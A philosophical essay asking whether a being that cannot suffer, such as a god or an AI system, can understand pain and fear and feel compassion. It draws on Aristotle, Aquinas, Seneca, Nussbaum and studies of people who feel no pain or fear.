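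Experience may make more difference to judging how much a pain matters. After the drawer, Mary might well say she had no idea it was that bad. Suppose the builder's physiotherapist recommends an exercise that will hurt for ten minutes a day and may give him back the use of two fingers. A friend who has had painful treatment can draw on her memory before she advises him. An invulnerable being would have to ask patients who had done the exercise whether they would do it again. It might reach a better answer, since it could ask hundreds of them and the friend remembers only her own case. Hills would object if the being took someone's word for what the builder ought to do, because that would not give it moral understanding. But the patients would be telling it how bad the exercise was, and it would still have to judge for itself whether regaining the use of two fingers was worth the pain. The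 builder may not want its opinion, but that concerns its moral authority rather than its understanding.

The hardest case for this view is pain that has no lasting effect on a person's life. Under some sedatives, a patient may cry out during an operation and remember nothing afterwards. The pain does not disrupt her plans or her sleep. A being that knew pain only by its effects might wrongly conclude that her pain did not matter. Someone would have to tell it that she hated the pain while it lasted and wanted it to stop.

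To make sense of that, the being would need to know what it is to want something to stop, though it could learn this without feeling pain. An immortal who has been bored has wanted something to stop, and can be told that the patient's wish was far stronger. A being that had never minded anything could repeat the explanation and even apply it correctly to other patients, but it would have to rely on people who do mind things for the meaning of "mind", much as Putnam relied on people who could recognise elms for the meaning of "elm".

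## Is compassion possible without shared vulnerability?

Compassion is the hardest virtue to attribute to an invulnerable being, because many writers have thought that people feel it only for troubles they might have themselves. If they are right, a being that couldn't be hurt would feel no compassion for the builder who can't cut up his own food, however much it knew about strokes. These writers also call the emotion "pity" or "mercy", because translators have used all three words for the Greek *eleos* and the Latin *misericordia*.

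### Who feels pity?

Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, defines pity as pain at a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it, and that the person feeling pity might expect to happen to himself or a friend soon. The book is a guide for public speakers, so Aristotle describes which listeners are likely to feel pity. He lists old people, people who have come through a disaster, people with parents, wives or children, and the educated, because they think ahead. He does not expect pity from people who think themselves immensely fortunate, because they count safety from harm among their blessings.

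According to Aristotle, people who have lost everything don't feel pity, because they think nothing worse can happen to them. They are as vulnerable to harm as anyone, but they have stopped expecting it. So on his account, pity depends on whether people expect harm, and their expectations can be wrong.

The words "or a friend" matter too, because a god with a mortal friend could expect evils to befall the friend. Nussbaum's *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) mentions the scene in the *Iliad* where Priam begs Achilles for his son's body. Achilles is slow to see himself as an ordinary mortal, so Priam reminds him of his own father, who is as old as Priam. The appeal could have worked just as well on an immortal Achilles, because his father would still have been old.

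Nussbaum also quotes *Emile*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's eighteenth-century book on education. Rousseau writes that kings have no pity for their subjects because they "count on never being human beings", and that the rich are hard on the poor because they have no fear of poverty. He wants his pupil to learn that he could lose his health and money at any moment.

Kings are poor evidence about invulnerable beings. They are not really safe, since some have been overthrown or killed, and they differ from their subjects in other ways too. They seldom meet peasants, and many grow up believing that peasants deserve their place. A king who believes that may feel no pity for them even if he fears a revolution.

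People can also know that they share a danger and still feel little. A few years after an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon, Adam Smith imagined another one swallowing up all of China. He thought that a humane European would make some sad remarks about it and then sleep soundly, but would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. This man feels little because he has no connection with the people who died, not because he lacks a sense of shared danger, since Smith's readers knew that earthquakes could kill Europeans too.

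### Aquinas finds another route

In *Mercy*, a question in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether people feel mercy because of some defect, or weakness, in themselves. He argues roughly that mercy is sorrow over another person's misery, but people feel sorrow about what is bad for themselves. So someone can feel sorrow over another's misery only if he regards it as in some way his own.

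Aquinas thinks mercy can come from love, because a man who loves his friend thinks of him as another self and of his friend's troubles as his own. Following Aristotle, he thinks it can also arise when the trouble is close enough to reach the man next. He says the old and the wise are inclined to mercy because they know misfortune may come to them, and the weak and fearful because they expect it. People who think they are too happy and powerful to be hurt are less inclined to it.

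Pity requires some distance from the sufferer, even when it comes from love. Aristotle tells of a king, Amasis, who did not weep when his son went to his death but wept when he saw a friend begging. Aristotle says the friend's fate was pitiful, while the son's was terrible. Aquinas agrees that people feel pain rather than pity at their children's misfortunes, as they do at their own wounds.

God seems to be a counterexample to the claim that mercy depends on weakness, since the Bible calls him merciful and Aquinas believes he has no defects. Aquinas replies that God is merciful only because he loves people as something of his own. So the callousness of safe and powerful people does not show that safety makes mercy impossible. A duke who has never worried about money may feel nothing for the poor in general but be very upset when his old gardener can't pay for a doctor.

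Aquinas even thinks that mercy suits an invulnerable being best. He holds that relieving others' needs belongs to someone who stands above them, so he considers mercy in itself the greatest of the virtues. He ranks it below charity, the love that unites beings to God, only for those who have someone above them. It is therefore strange that MacIntyre lists mercy among the virtues of acknowledged dependence, since God, who depends on no one, would have it most perfectly.

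This account has a gap, because Aquinas's reasoning begins with mercy as a kind of sorrow, but he does not think that God feels sorrow. In *Whether mercy can be attributed to God?*, another part of the *Summa*, he says that mercy belongs to God in its effect and not as a passion. Church Life Journal's *What Makes Mercy an Attribute of God?* quotes his explanation that sorrowing over misery does not belong to God but taking it away does. If God feels no sorrow, his love has to explain why he helps, rather than how he comes to feel sorrow over troubles that are not his own.

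Anselm of Canterbury raised the same difficulty two centuries earlier. In *How he is compassionate and passionless*, a chapter of his *Proslogion*, he tells God that a being without passions cannot feel sympathy, and that compassion means having a heart that is wretched for the wretched. He then asks where wretched people get their great consolation. He answers that God is compassionate in terms of human experience but not in terms of his own being, because people feel the effect of compassion without God having the feeling.

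This answer is incomplete unless God also means to help, because people in pain feel the effect of morphine too, and morphine is not compassionate. Aquinas's account of human mercy helps explain what such an intention might be like. He distinguishes mercy as a passion from mercy as a movement of the will, in which a person is displeased by what is bad for someone else and lets reason govern the response. He counts only the second as a virtue. A person can be displeased without being sad. For example, a retired engineer who sees a photograph of a badly built bridge may want very much to have it repaired, even though he will never cross it and isn't sad about it.

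*Pity and compassion as social virtues* (1999) divides these emotions into three parts: appreciating another person's suffering, feeling distress at it, and being moved to help. Anselm's God does not feel the distress. Whether the other two parts count as compassion depends partly on how we define the word. The more important question about an invulnerable being is whether anyone can properly appreciate suffering without feeling distress at it.

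### Is "it could happen to me" part of compassion?

Aristotle's account includes three beliefs: that the suffering is serious, that it is not mainly the sufferer's own fault, and that something similar could happen to the person who pities. Nussbaum set out these beliefs in an earlier essay, quoted in *Compassion and the moral emotions (Nussbaum)* (2021), and remarked that each seemed to be necessary. In *Upheavals of Thought* she disagrees with Aristotle about the last one. Her own account of compassion requires these judgements:

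- something serious and bad has happened to someone;
- the person did not bring it on herself, or suffers out of proportion to her fault;
- the person matters to the one who feels compassion, so that her trouble affects how well his own life is going.

Nussbaum calls the last judgement "eudaimonistic", from *eudaimonia* (Greek for "flourishing"), but she does not mean that it is selfish. A father can regard his daughter's illness as a disaster in his life without thinking about his own interests.

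She then argues that the thought "this could happen to me" helps people see how bad someone's situation is but is not part of the emotion itself. An omniscient god, she says, ought to know what human suffering means without thinking about risks to itself, and a loving god would care about it. In her 2002 lecture *Compassion & terror*, Nussbaum says again that the thought is "not strictly necessary", and finds nothing confused in the idea of an invulnerable god that has compassion for mortals.

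She considers the thought very important for human beings, and often indispensable. One of her examples comes from the historian Christopher Browning, who describes a man who refused to help shoot a group of Jews, explaining that there were children among them and that he had three children himself. The Nazis regularly spoke of Jews as vermin or cargo, which made it easier for the killers to avoid such thoughts.

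Nussbaum's account of seriousness also makes it more plausible that an invulnerable being could feel compassion. She holds that the onlooker judges how bad the situation is by his best idea of a good human life, and does not have to copy the sufferer's feelings. She imagines a Roman aristocrat who weeps because his peacocks' tongues have not arrived in time for dinner. Although his misery is real, he should get little compassion, while a malnourished woman in an Indian village who thinks her life is going well should get a great deal. Smith observes that people feel compassion for a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, although he has no anguish for them to share.

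Smith thought that people pity a man who has lost his reason by imagining what they would feel in his place if they could somehow keep their present judgement. That would be difficult for a being that could never lose its reason. But Nussbaum describes a less personal way of judging. A small cut on the lip is a nuisance to most people but may end a trumpeter's career. She can feel compassion for the trumpeter because she agrees that it is terrible for anyone to lose his work and his means of expression, whatever they are. An invulnerable being could reason in the same way, and if it has ever cared about doing something, it knows roughly what the trumpeter has lost.

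Aquinas defines misery as undergoing what one does not want, whereas a happy person has what he wants. He says misery is worse when it spoils something a person has chosen and hoped for, and worst when someone who has always pursued good things keeps meeting with bad ones. This account does not refer to what pain feels like, so a being that wants things can learn it.

The judgement that the sufferer matters creates more difficulty. According to Nussbaum, someone who has compassion must make herself vulnerable "in the person of another". She considers several supposedly invulnerable beings and finds some vulnerability in each. Zeus weeps for Sarpedon, who is his son. The Christian God suffers and dies in the person of Christ. The bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who has escaped suffering and pities those who have not, once suffered as they do. She thinks that even a god without such a history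 becomes somewhat needy if it grows attached to mortals.

A god like this does not have to age or die, but its own life goes well only if particular people are well, which is a form of dependence. If compassion is painful, the god can also suffer. So Nussbaum's account allows compassion in a being that lacks some of the four vulnerabilities but not in one that lacks all of them.

### Seneca's calm helper

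The Stoics thought that people would be better off without pity. *Trois traits négatifs de la misericordia dans le De clementia* explains that they divided the passions into desire, pleasure, fear and distress, and classed pity (*misericordia*) as distress at the misfortunes of others. The sage is by definition immune to distress, so he cannot feel pity.

The Roman Stoic Seneca defends this view in *On Clemency*, which he wrote for the young emperor Nero. He wants a ruler to have plenty of clemency, meaning leniency in punishing. But he calls pity a disorder of the mind and compares it to weak eyes that water at the sight of someone else's sore eyes.

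Seneca says the sage will do everything that people who feel pity do. He will rescue the shipwrecked sailor, take in the exile, return children to their weeping mothers and bury the criminal's body. He will dry other people's tears without shedding his own. He gives to a beggar as if sharing something that belonged to them both, while some tender-hearted people fling money at the beggar and shrink from his touch. Like a god, he looks kindly on everyone in trouble. Seneca also thinks the sage helps better because he is calm, since sorrow makes people bad at judging a situation and planning what to do.

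Anyone who has been ill will see some truth in this. If the builder's daughter cries while she cuts up his food, he has to comfort her as well as eat. He would much rather have the nurse wash him, because she doesn't cry.

Nussbaum presents the Stoic objection to pity fairly and at length in *Compassion*, a later chapter of her book. The Stoics believed that everyone has the same capacity for virtue, which gives all people an equal dignity that no misfortune can take away. They thought pity insulted the sufferer by implying that he needed more than virtue to live well. They also thought that pity favoured people close at hand and had the same root as cruelty. A man who thinks that losing his property is a disaster will pity others who lose theirs, but he will also want revenge on anyone who takes his.

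The Stoics made people safe from misfortune by denying that it really harmed them. The Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius recommended comforting a man who laments his bad luck as one would comfort a child who has lost a toy, while remembering that it was only a toy. Nussbaum objects that this leaves little point in helping. If a weeping mother has lost nothing of real importance, it is hard to see why a Stoic sage should bother to bring back her child.

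Nussbaum finds the same problem in what Seneca says about slaves. He tells masters not to beat them or use them for sex, but when someone calls a man a slave, he asks whether slavery will do the man any harm. Nussbaum argues that if slavery does him no harm because his soul is free, a beating doesn't harm him either, and Seneca has no grounds to object to it. She also doubts that people who care about nothing outside their own virtue will have much energy for helping anyone. Marcus trained himself to think of fine wine as grape juice and of sex as the rubbing together of membranes. She thinks somebody who has talked himself out of so many attachments will have only what Aristotle called a "watery" kind of concern.

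One Stoic answer is that nature leads people to prefer health, freedom and the company of their children, even though happiness does not depend on these things. So the sage can have a reason to return the child without believing that the mother's happiness depends on it. Nussbaum doubts that such a reason could justify taking serious risks. But some Stoics did risk their lives for political liberty. She considers them inconsistent, and perhaps they were, but they did not lack the motivation to act.

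A Stoic can also question Nussbaum's use of compassion as a fairly reliable guide to what really matters in life. *Role of emotions in the capabilities approach* (2024) argues that she begs the question when she uses compassion to support her moral theory, given her own view of what emotions are. A Stoic could add that if compassion includes the judgement that losing a child is a serious harm, then feeling compassion is not independent proof that the judgement is true. This objection is fair, but it does not make the Stoic judgement any more believable, since most people who had met the mother would still think that she had lost more than a toy.

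Seneca's ideal combines calm with the belief that misfortunes are not real harms, and Nussbaum's best arguments are against the belief. An invulnerable being could have the calm without the belief. It could judge that the stroke was a disaster for the builder, want very much to help him, and feel no distress. This is close to what Aquinas meant by mercy as a movement of the will. The being's concern could also be strong, because its calm would come from having no capacity for distress and not from learning to care less, as Marcus's did.

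### What love would give an invulnerable being

All this assumes that an invulnerable being can love someone. Rousseau said he did not understand how anyone who needed nothing could love anything. Human love usually begins with a baby's needs, but sometimes people come to need someone only because they love her. A couple who were perfectly content without children may have a daughter and find that they could no longer be happy if anything happened to her. A god might come to love people in the same way, and depend on them only afterwards.

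Aquinas's God does not become dependent even then, because nothing that happens to people can make him worse off. This hardly matters for some kinds of help, such as cutting up the builder's food, which a helper with a good will and steady hands can do. But people also want others to mind what happens to them. If the builder's daughter told him calmly that she wished him well and that nothing that happened to him could make her day any worse, he would be hurt, however well she helped him. He would have reason to think that she lacked compassion, but not yet that she failed to understand his situation.

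An immortal that loved the builder as much as his daughter does might still fail to understand what he needs. It might bring him whatever he wanted before he could ring the bell, and do up his shirt the moment he reached for a button. Despite its good will, it would deprive him of the chance to use his bad hand and to learn to ask for help. In Nussbaum's example, the god knows what human suffering means because it is omniscient, and cares about it because it is loving. A loving god that was not omniscient would therefore have to learn what human suffering means.

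Sharing someone's vulnerability does not guarantee understanding either, and can even hinder it. A friend who had a mild stroke and was back at work in six weeks may give the builder especially bad advice. Nussbaum gives another example in *Compassion & terror*. Euripides wrote *The Trojan Women*, about the enslaved women of a conquered city, for an Athenian audience that had recently voted to kill the men of Melos and enslave its women and children. In the play, the queen of Troy calls on Zeus by the title of an Athenian official. Nussbaum wonders whether the Athenians managed to pity the Trojans only by imagining them as Greeks like themselves, which would have done nothing for the people of Melos. An immortal would be less likely to assume that others are like itself, since it would know it was a poor model for a human being.

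Love does give the immortal a reason to go on learning. An indifferent observer that had traced the builder's bad temper to the damage in his brain might look no further. One that loved him would notice that he was still miserable despite its help, and would ask him why. He could tell it to leave the buttons alone until he rang. His daughter finds it so painful to watch him struggle that she usually steps in too early. The immortal, if it feels nothing of the kind, could wait all afternoon, so it would also have to ask him how long it should let him struggle.

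## What do people who have never felt pain or fear understand?

We cannot study a god directly, but a few people never feel pain, and a few others feel almost no fear. Psychologists have tested what both groups know about the feelings they lack. If the argument from experience is right that nobody can fully grasp pain or fear without having felt it, these people should do badly.

People who have never felt pain or fear are still vulnerable. According to Genetics Home Reference, people born with congenital insensitivity to pain can tell hot from cold but may not notice that a drink is burning their tongue, and their injuries often shorten their lives. Other people brought them up, they can be lonely or bereaved, and they will die. Their cases therefore test what someone can understand when one experience is missing from an otherwise ordinary human life. If they cannot understand other people's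 pain, a being that has never suffered at all probably can't either. Even if they can, that being might not, because it has less experience to draw on.

### Rating a stranger's sprained ankle

*Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes a study of twelve people who had felt no pain anywhere in their bodies since birth. Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at a Paris pain clinic, ran it with two colleagues. The patients did not flinch or grimace at long pinpricks, hard pinches or a temperature of 50 degrees. They and a larger comparison group then rated how much various things would hurt, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of other people's pain matched the comparison group's, and they were about as likely to see pain in people's faces.

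The patients did worse with video clips of accidents that showed no pained faces and had no cries on the soundtrack. In one clip a boxer badly sprains his ankle, and in another a woman falls forward on a treadmill. The patients gave these accidents significantly lower pain ratings, disagreed more among themselves, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

A likely explanation is that people talk a lot about dentists and very little about treadmills. The patients had learned from conversation how much familiar injuries hurt, and they could judge others from people's faces. When they had neither, they had to guess. A nurse who felt no pain could learn that the builder's bad shoulder would be sore, and she would notice if he winced. She would be most likely to hurt him if he were too proud to wince, as he probably would be.

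Some patients made up for the missing experience better than others. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the team's report, found that patients who scored higher on an emotional empathy questionnaire also saw more pain in the faces and the accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. Perhaps people who have felt pain can roughly judge how much a fall hurts without trying, while those who haven't must care enough to work it out. But twelve patients is a small sample for a correlation, and a higher pain rating is not always more accurate. The team concluded that people can perceive and empathize with others' pain without a normal experience of it themselves, though they may greatly underestimate pain that doesn't show. They contrasted their patients with the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who feels no pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon.

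In a second study, Danziger's team scanned the brains of thirteen pain-free patients and thirteen other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that two areas associated with pain, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Danziger told Science News that he had expected "a huge difference" (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

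A later experiment makes it doubtful that Danziger's patients were feeling pain on other people's behalf. Radiology Business' *The ‘pain matrix’ may only be peripherally related to pain* describes how Tim Salomons and colleagues applied painful stimuli to the hands of two people who cannot feel pain. The whole network of "pain" areas responded normally, though neither person felt any pain. If the network can be active in someone who feels no pain, its activity in Danziger's patients is poor evidence that they shared anyone's pain.

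Higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas along the brain's midline that help people take someone else's perspective, but only among the patients. Danziger said empathy is "far from automatic" for people who feel no pain, and suggested that they may relate the injuries they see to emotional pain they have felt themselves. A being that had never suffered could not draw on anything like a patient's grief for a parent, which is awful and beyond her control.

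Danziger does not think the patients are so unusual. In *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?* (Le Quotidien du Médecin), he remarks that everyone is more or less insensitive to other people's pain when they can't see it in a face or a wound. Doctors who treat chronic pain therefore have to imagine it, as these patients do.

Other researchers have studied the question by temporarily dulling pain in people who normally feel it. If people understand the pain of someone else's burnt hand by replaying pain in their own, dulling pain in that hand should weaken their response. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* tested this on 45 people, using a sham painkilling gel on the right hand. The gel reduced their own pain there, but not their empathy for people with injured right hands. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain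 responses to pain seen in others* did find a weaker response, but hypnosis may change more than pain, including how closely people attend to what they see. Everyone in these experiments had felt pain before, so neither study tests what someone who has never felt it could know.

### A woman who tried to stroke a tarantula

Researchers know more about one American woman, S.M., than about anyone else who lives without fear. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdalae, a pair of brain structures that scientists have long linked to fear. The damage probably developed in late childhood and adolescence, so she had some years to learn what fear was like.

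In *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (1995), Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues found that she had no trouble talking about fear. She knew that a dark alley at night frightens people, that their hearts pound and that they try to run away. When she sorted 28 emotion words into piles, she put "scared" with "terrified" and "alarmed", as other people do.

S.M. had much more trouble with photographs of faces. She rated the fear in frightened faces five standard deviations below the average for twelve patients whose brain damage had spared the amygdala. She drew skilful happy, sad and angry faces from memory, but said she did not know what a frightened face would look like. After repeated prompting, she drew a cowering figure with its hair standing on end, the only one of her six drawings that did not show the face from the front.

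At this stage S.M. seemed to be excellent evidence for the argument from experience, since she knew the vocabulary of fear but couldn't recognise fear in other people's faces. Ten years later, the same laboratory found that she hardly ever looked at people's eyes, which matter more for recognising fear than for any other emotion. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005) reports that when the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became "entirely normal". Presumably she felt no more fear than before, so a lack of fear cannot have been what stopped her recognising it.

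This result is only partly encouraging for an invulnerable observer. BioEd Online reports that S.M. stopped looking at the eyes unless constantly reminded. The researchers came to think that the amygdala helps direct people's gaze. A being with nothing to direct its attention in this way might be able to recognise every sign of distress and still miss most of them unless someone kept pointing them out.

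S.M. is also not typical of patients with amygdala damage. About half of those reported recognise fear normally, according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*. Others who struggle to recognise fear in faces can still recognise it from gestures or tone of voice, according to *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions*.

Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten S.M. to find out whether she could feel fear herself (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011). She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders. In an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, asked fifteen times if she could touch one of the bigger and more dangerous ones, and had to be stopped from touching a tarantula. In a haunted house, she led five strangers down the dark corridors, calling "This way guys, follow me!" while they hung back and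 screamed. When an actor dressed as a monster jumped out at her, she poked him in the head, which frightened him. She found horror films entertaining, but said most people would probably find them scary.

She also carried an electronic diary that prompted her to rate her feelings three times a day. In 156 entries over three months, she gave "afraid", "scared" and "nervous" the lowest possible rating, along with "guilty" and "ashamed". The researchers had no comparable diaries from other people, so it is hard to say how unusual her ratings for "guilty" and "ashamed" are.

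S.M. could describe danger in general and predict how others would react to it, but this knowledge did little to guide her own behaviour. What she could explain in an interview did not come to mind in the pet shop. She has been threatened with a knife and with a gun, and was nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think she has met so many threats partly because she has difficulty detecting them.

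An invulnerable being would not need fear to protect itself, but it might be looking after people who did. The women in the haunted house could safely ignore S.M.'s pace, but a child following a fearless guide along a cliff path would be in more danger, even if the guide could explain very well why people fear heights.

### Was S.M. brave?

Two experienced psychologists interviewed S.M. without knowing anything about her condition. *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* (2007) reports that she struck them as a survivor, "resilient" and even "heroic" in how she had dealt with her troubles. But they also noticed that she was strangely dispassionate about those troubles and seemed to lack a normal sense of danger.

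On Foot's account of courage, a fearless person can be brave if she sees the danger and cares about what she might lose. S.M. seems to have recognized the danger mainly in what she said about it. The psychologists, who had presumably felt fear themselves, apparently credited her with overcoming feelings she did not have. Their experience of fear helped them see why most people would have found her life hard, but it also led them to misjudge what it had been like for her.

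In these experiments, no one asked S.M. what courage is, or whether a frightened soldier who goes back for a friend is braver than a calm one. She had what she needed to begin answering, including the knowledge that fear makes people want to run. We don't know whether she would judge difficult cases well.

### Thirty seconds of panic

S.M. did feel terror again, during an experiment. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes how she and two other women with amygdala damage took one deep breath of a gas containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, gasped for air and tried to tear off their masks. Only three of twelve healthy people panicked. Before the test, though, many of the healthy people began to sweat, while the three patients waited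 calmly.

So S.M. can feel at least one kind of fear, which comes from inside her body. The Martinos Center's *‘It’s All in the Eyes’* quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's conclusion that people can feel and perceive fear without an amygdala. S.M. was therefore never completely fearless, though she was unafraid of nearly everything that frightens other people.

The experiment is also the closest real case to Jackson's story of Mary, who knows all about red before she sees it. The women said the sensations were completely new to them, but they called them "panic". The Psychologist asks how they knew what to call it if they normally lived without fear. They may have kept some memory of fear from childhood. Or they may have learned from other people that panic involves a racing heart and a desperate wish to escape, and recognised it from that description. If the second explanation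 is right, S.M. already knew a good deal about what panic is, and learned what it feels like when she inhaled the gas. It would be worth knowing whether the experience made her kinder to nervous people.

### Bananas, stop signs and cars

People born blind provide a clearer test of how much language can teach, because many of them have never seen any colour. The philosopher John Locke thought that such a person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of colour. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have found nearly the opposite, that people born blind may not know facts like this but do have a deeper understanding of colour.

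According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind people in one of Bedny's studies understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Both groups also expected two stop signs to match, but not two cars, because a stop sign has to be easy to recognise. Both groups reasoned similarly about invented objects. However, the blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red.

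An earlier study by Bedny's group compared what twenty blind and twenty sighted adults knew about animals' appearance. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Optometry Today's *Elephant or hippo* (2019) reports that both groups organised the animals in broadly similar ways, with colour the main exception. Colour is the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. They seem instead to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but can't infer that an elephant is grey from knowing that it is a mammal.

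Hills's account of moral understanding requires this kind of ability. To understand why the builder owes the nurse thanks, a person has to give the reason and apply it to a new case. Reasons connect with one another, while the colours of animals often don't. An invulnerable being could learn that people hate to feel helpless, that being watched makes it worse, and that turning away to fold a towel gives a man a moment's privacy. It could then work out why a porter might pretend not to have heard him crying.

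The comparison with blindness is limited. Pain is bad largely because of how it feels, while a blind person who has never seen red has not missed anything that makes red good or bad. Bedny's results show that people can learn how an experience fits into the rest of the world without having had it, but not how well they can learn how much it matters. Danziger's videos are better evidence on that question, and the patients who watched them underestimated the pain.

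### People who have been there

People who have been through something can still judge it badly, though these studies used comparison groups as the standard because their members had felt pain and fear. Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren showed this in a series of experiments in 2015. They told people taking part in a "polar plunge", a jump into Lake Michigan in March, about a man called Pat who had lost his nerve and pulled out. Those who heard about Pat a week after jumping felt less compassion for him and more contempt than those who heard before jumping.

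In another experiment, more than two hundred people read about a man who could not find work and ended up selling drugs. People who had been unemployed and got through it judged him more harshly than people who were still unemployed or had never been unemployed. The third case was a bullied teenager. People who had been bullied themselves were especially sympathetic when he was coping well, but the least sympathetic when he lashed out violently.

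Ruttan and her colleagues explain this by people forgetting how hard an ordeal was, combined with knowing that they got through it, which leads them to conclude that others should too. Most people don't expect this. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would be kinder to the boy who lashed out, 99 chose the one who had been bullied.

Unemployment and bullying don't happen to people at random, so those who had been through them may have differed from the others in other ways. The plunge is better evidence, because the same kind of people answered before and after. But it was a mild and voluntary ordeal, and in all three cases people were harsh towards someone who had failed. The friend who was back at work six weeks after his mild stroke might be wonderful company for the builder on a good day but unbearable when the builder refuses to try the stairs.

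Shared experience may make people more concerned for others without making them better at understanding them. Sara Hodges and colleagues (2010) showed videos of new mothers to women who had recently had a baby, women who were pregnant and women who had never had a child. The women who had recently had a baby were more concerned for the mothers, but the researchers found little evidence that they were better at working out what the mothers had been thinking. Some evidence also suggests that being in a great deal of pain does not sharpen people's response to pain in others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites studies in which people with chronic pain had weaker responses in the brain's body-sensing areas when they watched others in pain, though a weaker brain response need not mean less concern.

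People who lack an experience make a different mistake by overestimating how bad it is. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people and found that just over half of those with serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Most outsiders expect much worse, and Albrecht and Devlieger called this mismatch the "disability paradox".

Disabled people may use the word "good" differently because they have lowered their expectations. Nussbaum's example of a woman who has lived for years on one meal a day, and says it is enough, is a reason not to take every such report at face value. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this problem by asking 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people how they felt at random moments. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. The healthy people, asked to imagine life on dialysis,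 predicted that they would be much more miserable than the patients were. This method addresses some of the suspicion, because reporting a mood at a given moment involves less judgement about one's life as a whole. It cannot show that the patients had lost nothing that mattered, because a person can be in a good mood and still be missing a great deal.

Former patients can make the outsider's mistake too. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked people about living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. People whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with one lower than people who still had theirs. They had lived with a colostomy but no longer remembered how well they had got used to it.

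These mistakes are opposites. People who have come through an ordeal may think it was easier than it was, while people who have never had a condition, or have recovered from it, may think it is worse than it is. An invulnerable being could make either mistake. It might find the builder's fear of the stairs silly because stairs have never frightened it, or be so struck by his helplessness that it thought his life was hardly worth living. Before his stroke, the builder would probably have thought the same of such a life, and said he would rather die than let a nurse wash him.

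## Are AI systems invulnerable, and do they lack moral authority for that reason?

People who cannot feel pain still go through nearly everything else that happens to human beings, but almost none of it happens to an AI system. Most current systems are either language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, or agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Ageing is the only one of the four conditions that these systems clearly escape, even though they look invulnerable. A model is a file of numbers, and a copy made ten years later is as good as the original, although its knowledge will be out of date.

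It is less clear how far AI systems are invulnerable to death. Engineers can copy a model and restore it from a backup, so it can survive a fire in one data centre, but not the deletion of every copy. This is closer to what Fischer calls medical immortality than to being unable to die. The answer also depends on whether the system is the model or a single conversation, since one model may hold thousands of conversations at once and many end within minutes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, suggest that something that lasted only a few minutes could perhaps feel. They find it much less clear that it could be a person, because a person's sense of justice and idea of a good life extend over time.

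Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no sign that philosophers and scientists will agree about it. If AI systems feel nothing, it is hard to see how even deletion could harm them. A cracked screen damages a laptop but isn't bad for the laptop, because a laptop has no point of view. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a being without feelings could still have a good of its own. They compare such a being to an artist who cares only about her work, not her own happiness. An AI might similarly have aims, and failing at them would be bad for it. The comparison is imperfect, since the artist would presumably be upset if somebody slashed her canvas.

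### Maintenance and care

Every AI system relies on people to write the text it learns from, build its chips, pay for its electricity and correct its mistakes. But a dishwasher relies on people too, so this reliance alone is not dependence in MacIntyre's sense.

MacIntyre thinks a child needs particular people who will go on caring for her however she turns out. A company trains a model because it expects the model to be useful, and usually withdraws it when a better one is ready. This relationship is more like a customer's with his butcher than a parent's with a child. Training is also conditional in a way MacIntyre thinks good parenting cannot be, because engineers keep changing the model until it turns out as they want.

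AI systems are more like people in needing correction from others. Testers find faults in a model that are missing from its descriptions of itself, much as a manager's staff know better than he does whether he is patient. But the manager has to listen to his staff, care about what they say and try to change. A model can adjust its answers after a correction during a conversation, but lasting changes mostly come from engineers who retrain it.

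MacIntyre argues that people who depend on others also owe something in return. An AI can owe such a debt only if it has received a benefit, which again depends on whether anything is good or bad for it. If something is, its debts might resemble the ones he describes. It learned to use language from millions of strangers and could never work out what it owed each of them, but it could help other people who need it.

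### What an illness teaches

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two of its departments, holds that human intelligence grows through a person's bodily and emotional history. It says that training on data is fundamentally different, even when the data include records of human experience. An AI system might learn a great deal about illness from what patients have written, but the note says that "so much can be learned from an illness" and that no device that works only with data can match that. It adds that no AI can genuinely experience empathy, because the body plays a central part in emotion and because empathy includes grasping what people mean by their silences.

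The builder's experience supports some of this. His stroke taught him how much it helps when a nurse turns away to fold a towel. Few patients would think to write that down, so a system that had read thousands of their memoirs might never have encountered it. Danziger's pain-free patients had the same trouble with accidents that people seldom talk about. But someone could fill this gap by asking the builder, and the Vatican would need a further argument to show that he could not put what he learned into words.

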